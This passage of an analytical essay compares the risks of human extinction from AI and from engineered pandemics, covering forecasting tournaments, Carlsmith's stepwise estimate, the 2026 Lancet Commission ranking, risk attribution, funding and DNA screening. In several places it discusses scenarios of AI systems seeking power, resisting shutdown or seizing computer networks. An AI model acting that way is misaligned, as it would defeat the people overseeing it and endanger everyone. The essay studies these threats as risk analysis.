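Shendruk adds that pooling many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. That is too strong as a general rule, since taking the median of the tournament's forecasts made them considerably more accurate on the 38 questions. But pooling removes only the errors that people don't share. If *n* forecasters each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

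σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If 88 forecasters make unrelated errors, their average is about nine times as accurate as one person's forecast. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes less than a third of the error, however many people take part. Forecasters who have read the same arguments and never seen the event probably share much of their error. In the 2025 results on AI, for example, both groups were wrong in the same direction.

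Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, replies that researchers can still study a risk that has no historical frequency. They can investigate how a disaster might happen and test parts of the process. He wants forecasters to state their assumptions and say which observations would change their minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate for AI partly meets this standard. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of four claims about the period to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

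1. People will be able to build AI systems capable of planning and gaining power, at a reasonable cost (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion (65%).

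Multiplying these gives about 14%. Further steps, from enormous damage to permanent disaster, reduced his estimate for existential catastrophe to 5%. The numbers are still judgements, and Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guesses can mislead when the uncertainties are linked. But readers who disagree can identify the step they think is wrong and work out how changing it affects the result, which they can't do with Hubinger's ">10%". The cybersecurity incidents of 2026, for example, are relevant to the third and fourth claims.

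This only partly answers Khlaaf. Researchers can test some of the steps, but they still cannot test the last ones, where most of the disagreement about extinction lies. Accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to views on extinction, so checking forecasts about the early steps has not yet helped to identify whose judgement to trust about the rest.

Another reply is that people have to act before anyone can know the odds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety although he was unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average (0.001 × 8.2 billion). The calculation holds if he means a tenth of a percentage point and the risk is at least that large.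 That reduction would be a small part of Ord's 10% but more than a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.38%, and Fodor's estimate is too low for it to be possible. Uncertainty is a good reason to investigate, but the size of the benefit still depends on which estimate of the risk is right.

Khlaaf's objection also applies to biology, since nobody can test Ord's one in thirty estimate for engineered pandemics. Researchers can check more of the early steps than they can for AI, because they have records of smaller outbreaks, attacks and laboratory accidents, but estimating whether those steps would lead to extinction requires the same kind of judgement.

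### The Lancet Commission of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, the *Lancet* Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented a report in Berlin that ranked such threats. The medical journal had set up this large panel of health experts in 2022, chaired by Christopher Murray, who directs a health statistics institute at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the Commission named 17 threats and placed two alone at the top of a "threat pyramid" because they had "extinction potential" before 2100. These were nuclear conflict, with the famine that would follow, and malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. The Commission considered both unlikely.

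The Commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, it modelled better and worse futures from 2025 to 2100 and counted the difference between them as avoidable loss. A billion DALYs equals the harm of about two COVID-19 pandemics. Obesity had the largest total, at 23.1 billion DALYs. The totals overlap because one person can suffer from several of the problems, so they can't be added together.

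凤凰网 gives about 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. On those figures, AI would be about a tenth worse than nuclear war, and obesity would be more than twice as bad as either. The totals need caution because they come from a contributor's article that also says the Commission thought AI could cause extinction only through biological weapons. But Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, quotes the Commission on another route, "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence".

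Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the Commission's figures for the probability of extinction from AI, 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists, to the 2022 tournament. The Commission did not produce a new estimate, so its figures do not independently confirm the tournament's results. The forecasts it used were four years old and came from people who had underestimated AI progress.

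The name of the threat also doesn't match what these figures cover. The tournament question covered extinction caused by AI in any way, whether people or the system itself intended it. The Commission used the answers for a threat it called "malicious AI", under which it counted loss of control. The figures roughly fit that category, but not the ordinary meaning of the words. The Euronews headline *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) would lead most readers to think the whole risk came from people misusing AI.

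Separating malicious use of AI from loss of control could change the ranking of the most likely causes of extinction. Superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. If less than a fifth of the AI risk came from malicious use, nuclear war would be a likelier cause of extinction than malicious use of AI. Nobody asked the forecasters to divide their estimates this way. But many of the arguments that Hadshar records are about AI systems resisting shutdown, using up resources that people need or fighting one another, which suggests that loss of control was a major concern for the forecasters.

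The Commission's list also has no separate entry for human misuse of biotechnology. It counts an attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design as malicious AI, but has no separate entry for a biological attack without AI or an accident with an engineered virus. The only pandemics among the other 15 threats are natural ones. The Commission also left out mirror life because nobody has created it yet and its dangers are too uncertain to measure.

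## How a ranking is calculated, and why it need not set priorities

The *Lancet* Commission counted a biological attack planned with AI as malicious AI. Another panel could have accepted the same facts and counted the attack as misuse of biotechnology. Anyone who ranks the two dangers has to decide where to count such overlapping cases, how many years to cover and what makes one disaster worse than another. Each decision can change the ranking. People who agree on the ranking may still disagree about where to spend additional money.

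### Where a joint danger belongs

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. On those figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points, or 80% of the new total. All of the increase comes from people using AI to do biology, so an analyst could attribute it to either technology.

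| Who gets the extra 1.2 points | AI | Biotechnology | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, because it raised the risk | 1.2% | 0.3% | AI |
| Biotechnology, because a pathogen does the killing | 0% | 1.5% | Biotechnology |
| Half each | 0.6% | 0.9% | Biotechnology |

The table leaves out AI dangers that involve no biology. Suppose these have a yearly chance *x* of killing as many people. An analyst who assigns the increase to AI compares 1.2% + *x* with 0.3%, so AI comes first whatever *x* is. One who assigns it to biotechnology compares *x* with 1.5%, so biotechnology comes first unless *x* is larger. If both think *x* is 0.5%, their rankings are opposite even though they agree about every probability.

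Neither is wrong. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new AI model needs to know how much risk the model would add. An official stocking hospitals for an epidemic has to prepare for the whole 1.5%, and most of the preparations are the same whether or not the attacker used AI.

In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes a risk from a *risk factor*. A risk is a particular way for a catastrophe to happen, such as a pandemic or an asteroid impact, while a risk factor makes other risks larger. He borrowed the idea from global health, where researchers divide ill health among diseases but also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. His main example is war between great powers. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the possibility of such a war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage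 points. This is far more than he attributes to all natural risks together.

In Ord's terms, AI is a risk because people might lose control of it, and a risk factor because it might help people cause epidemics. On the survey's figures, taking away AI would remove 1.2 points of epidemic risk, and taking away biotechnology would remove all 1.5. These add up to 2.7 points, more than the whole 1.5-point risk, because an attack that needs both technologies is prevented by removing either one. The two figures can be used separately, but not as shares of the total risk. Biotechnology could also be a risk factor for AI, if a hostile AI would need a pathogen to succeed.

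The 1.2-point figure is itself only illustrative, because the difference between two medians need not be the typical difference. For example, three experts might estimate 0.1%, 0.3% and 2% without the AI abilities, and 1.5%, 0.4% and 2.2% with them. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, as in the survey. But they think AI adds 1.4, 0.1 and 0.2 points, so the median increase is 0.2 points. Finding out how much the surveyed experts thought AI added would require comparing each expert's two answers.

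### How many years to count

As with Hawking's "near certainty", a constant yearly risk *p* adds up to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* over *n* years.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 53% | 78% |

The higher risk is five times the lower one in a single year but only three times over a century, because no probability can go above 100%. The formula assumes that *p* never changes, which is doubtful for both dangers.

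Forecasters of biological risk disagreed about which past rate to start from. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that teams in the 2022 tournament mentioned yearly rates of between 0.1% and 0.5% for a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity, depending on the period and the events they counted. Held constant from 2022 to 2100, those rates give a 7.5% to 32% chance of at least one such disease. Most forecasters went below the historical rate for natural diseases because medicine has improved, even though people travel more, populations are ageing, and changes in land use may help new diseases to emerge.

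The median forecasts for deliberate attacks were higher than the historical rate. Biorisk experts' medians for attacks by states and by other groups add up to 3.4 biological attacks by 2050 that would each kill at least 1,000 people, and superforecasters' medians add up to two. Many forecasters thought technology would enable more people to carry out such attacks.

A constant rate fits the AI forecasts even less well. Hadshar gives each group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Dividing the increase between one date and the next by the number of years between them gives a rough yearly risk.

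| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.03% | 0.14% |

These are differences between medians, so they are approximate too. But both groups seem to have expected the yearly rate to rise sharply after 2030 and fall modestly after 2050. Extending the superforecasters' yearly rate for the 2020s to the end of the century would give a total of about 0.1%, but they forecast 2.13%.

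An interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books asked Ord about the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which helps explain this pattern. A *state risk* lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, so they should get out of it quickly. A *transition risk* comes from moving from one situation to another, so they should move carefully. The arrival of superhuman AI looks more like a transition risk, while the danger that someone will release a pathogen looks more like a state risk, since it continues as long as people have the skills and materials.

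As an invented example, suppose that biotechnology carries a steady risk of 0.1% a year and that AI carries a single 5% risk twenty years from now. Over the next ten years, biotechnology is the greater danger, at 1% against 0%. Over thirty years, AI is greater, at 5% against 3%. Over a century, biotechnology is greater again, at 9.5% against 5%. The order changes twice as the period lengthens, although the estimates stay the same.

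Economists have also modelled risk that rises over time. In one version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI speeds up economic growth, and the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption. Steady exponential growth therefore raises the yearly risk by the same amount every year, and a short forecast would reveal very little about the long-term total. If the yearly risk started near zero and rose by 0.01 percentage points a year, the total would be about 0.5% after ten years, 2% after twenty and 39% after a hundred.

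The Forecasting Research Institute found that much of the disagreement about AI risk is about timing. In a project after the tournament, it brought together 22 people who were either sceptical or worried about AI. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. Their estimates were closer over the next thousand years, when the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or a disaster on a similar scale and the worried group saw a 40% chance. A sceptic might therefore rank biotechnology as the greater threat this century but put AI first over the next thousand years.

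The timing of a risk can matter less for a policy than for a ranking. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of research against a coming "time of perils". When the risk was based on the superforecasters' estimates, the result was essentially the same whether the perils began the following year or 15 years later.

### What makes one disaster worse

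The blog post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* converted the superforecasters' median forecasts into expected deaths. Its author had not checked the calculations, but the figures are easy to reproduce by assuming a population of about 10.3 billion in 2100.

The table applies the same method but counts extinction separately from smaller catastrophes, so no death is counted twice. It assumes each smaller catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the tournament's minimum for a catastrophe. The last row adds an illustrative 100 billion future people who would never live if humanity went extinct.

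| Expected losses by 2100, in millions | AI | Engineered pathogens | All pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in catastrophes short of extinction | 18 | 8 | 18 | 41 |
| The same, plus deaths in extinction | 57 | 9 | 20 | 48 |
| The same, plus 100 billion future lives | 437 | 19 | 32 | 122 |

The more weight someone gives to extinction and future generations, the larger AI's lead becomes, growing over engineered pathogens from about two to one in the first row to 23 to one in the last. In the second row, extinction accounts for two thirds of the deaths expected from AI. The first row is more suitable for someone who finds that scenario not credible, and there nuclear war ranks first and AI is level with pathogens in general.

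On these figures, though, no choice of values puts *engineered* pathogens ahead of AI. A different factual assumption could. For example, engineered pathogens would lead in the first row if engineered pandemics short of extinction killed an average of 23% of humanity while AI disasters killed 10%. The 10% threshold also leaves out part of the biological danger. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, five times the chance they gave for one that kills 10%. Someone who counts deaths among people now alive has good reason to include those smaller pandemics.

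Discounting the future has the opposite effect to counting future lives, because it favours whichever danger comes sooner. At the blog post's discount rate of 3% a year, a death in 2100 counts for about a tenth as much as a death in 2022. Careless discounting can also produce strange results. The post values cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by one hundredth at $8.4 billion to the US government if the period ends in 2050, but at $5.9 billion if it ends in 2100, even though the longer period includes all the earlier deaths. The numbers fit a calculation that treats every death as happening in the final year. The post's dollar values are therefore much less reliable than its death counts.

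Expected deaths can be used to judge whether a risk is acceptable, as well as to rank risks. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined safety limits for a physics experiment that some people feared could destroy the earth. With six billion people alive, a one in 50 million chance of that happening meant 120 expected deaths. Kent calculated that a limit consistent with radiation safety policy would be about one in a million billion a year, even if future generations were ignored. Counting them could justify a limit many orders of magnitude lower. Every well-known estimate for AI or engineered pandemics is far above Kent's limit, so both dangers are unacceptable by that standard, whichever is larger.

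### The size of a danger and the value of more effort

Spending on a large danger may be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it. People who choose between causes often consider three things together: *scale*, the size of the problem; *tractability*, how much of it extra effort would solve; and *neglectedness*, how little effort already goes into it.

How easily a risk can be reduced can matter more than its size. Superforecasters thought AI 2.7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe. If a given sum could remove 1% of the AI risk or 3% of the biological risk, spending it on biology would reduce the total risk slightly more. For extinction, they thought AI 38 times as likely to be the cause, so the same sum would have to remove at least 38% of the biological risk to match a 1% cut in the AI risk. Hadshar notes that in the extreme case, if nobody can do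 anything about AI risk, its size makes no difference to what people should do.

Neglect is a reason to fund a problem only if useful work is going undone. Cari Tuna, one of the largest private funders of work on both dangers, told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that neglectedness alone doesn't make a problem worth funding. People may be neglecting it because progress on it is hard.

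The 2022 tournament asked participants to divide resources as well as estimate risks. They allocated an extra $10,000, then the time of 100 new researchers who could work in many fields. They also divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything to avoid catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when they answered the $50 billion question after the tournament.

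This seems odd, because superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. They may have been thinking about extinction, for which they ranked AI as the most likely cause. Hadshar suggests they considered work on AI risk underfunded. The wording of the questions supports this, since the $10,000 and the researchers would add to existing efforts, while the $50 billion would start from nothing. Both groups also gave AI its smallest share on the $50 billion question. But the participants answered in 2022, and funding for AI safety has changed greatly since.

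### What each field receives

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of donors, lists grants totalling roughly $550 million in 2025, with about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million of the 2025 total. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as several countries set up national institutes.

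The amount spent on biosecurity depends greatly on what the word covers. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, from early 2024, estimates that up to $130 billion a year goes to all efforts to prevent or limit disease outbreaks. Private donors supply about $1 billion of that, and only about 4% of their money, or $40 million, goes to priorities aimed at the most extreme biological risks. The author worked on the project for less than 40 hours and stressed how uncertain the figures were. A reader also found that the estimate had greatly overstated the American share of government spending.

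Biosecurity received more than 200 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025 if it is defined broadly, but AI safety received about 14 times as much as biosecurity if it is defined narrowly. The narrow figure leaves out useful work, such as building influenza vaccine factories that could also help against an engineered virus. The broad figure includes a lot of spending that would do little in the worst cases. Ruhl, who advises donors at Founders Pledge, argues that most government health security spending doesn't target the most extreme pandemics and that philanthropists have to fill the gap. He also invites donations to a fund for this work, but the 4% estimate is consistent with his argument.

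A rough calculation shows how much the definition matters. Suppose that doubling a field's budget always removes the same share of its risk. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to

size of the risk ÷ money already spent.

If $550 million goes to AI and $40 million to biology, the next dollar does about five times as much good in biology, based on the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe. Based on their figures for extinction, it does nearly three times as much good in AI. If AI spending rises to $1.8 billion while biology stays at $40 million, the next dollar does slightly more good in biology even based on the extinction figures. If biology spending is $130 billion, the next dollar does far more good in AI on either measure.

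Biology's budget is unlikely to have stayed at $40 million. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from groups that work on catastrophic biological risks, mentions a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections. We also don't know whether doubling the two budgets would have equal effects. The calculation is still useful because it shows that neglectedness can reverse a ranking by size, and that a field can stop being neglected within a year or two. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible "funding shock" as new fortunes reach AI safety, and asks how much money the field could use well.

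Funding, too, is hard to attribute to a single risk. The bulletin counts an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 as AI safety money, but the foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity.

### Measures that serve both

Some measures are equally valuable whether an analyst classes the risk they reduce as AI risk or biological risk. The experts surveyed in 2025 thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together remove most of the epidemic risk that AI had added.

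DNA screening has advanced since the spring. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that will require researchers who take federal money for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. A federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), will test the screening systems, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

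It doesn't cover laboratories that use only private money. Two bills in Congress could close that gap, and in the summer Altman and Amodei, who both head AI companies, signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening of nucleic acid synthesis. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers, which could spread screening without a treaty.

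Screening may also become less effective. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new laboratory techniques and more capable AI agents have exposed weaknesses in current methods. Their employer, Sentinel Bio, funds pandemic prevention and is paying for improvements, but they say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

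Model safeguards have a different limit, since they do nothing about a laboratory accident that involves no AI. Neither measure would stop an AI system from taking over computer networks. Shared measures deserve early support because people who disagree about the ranking can agree on them, but these measures mainly address the overlap between the two dangers, so funders still have to decide how to divide the rest of the budget.

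### A portfolio or a single priority

The usual answer is to fund work on several problems at once. If early spending on a problem does more good than later spending, a government that puts everything into AI will miss cheap improvements in biosecurity. Dividing the money also limits the harm from a mistaken ranking, which is a serious possibility when estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of thousands. Hadshar points out that an individual's choice may depend mostly on personal fit, and an experienced virologist will probably do more good in biosecurity than as a beginner in AI safety, whichever danger is greater.

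"Fund both" avoids the hard choice of how much each should get. Under the same assumption about doubling, a completely new budget is best divided in proportion to the size of each risk. Based on the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe, AI would get 73% and engineered pathogens 27%. Based on their medians for extinction, AI would get 97% and engineered pathogens 3%. Two officials who both favour a portfolio could therefore disagree about almost a quarter of the money, for the same reasons they disagreed about the ranking.

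The case for a portfolio is also weaker for small donors. A government can spend so much on one problem that the next dollar there does noticeably less good, but a $10,000 donation is too small to have that effect. A person with that amount would do best to give it all to the most promising project and let other donors balance the total.

Monrad thinks even large funders have undervalued focus, and in 2026 he wrote an essay on why it beats breadth in philanthropy. One example from his field of what breadth can miss is securing the benchtop machines that print DNA in laboratories. Sentinel Bio considers this work necessary, yet Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone doing it full-time. They were recruiting people for the problem, so they had a reason to stress the gap. But a funder could support both AI safety and biosecurity, in whatever proportions, and still leave this work undone.

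The new American policy does cover those machines, and requires them to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. According to NTI, however, NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". A government can therefore endorse a measure that serves both causes without funding it.
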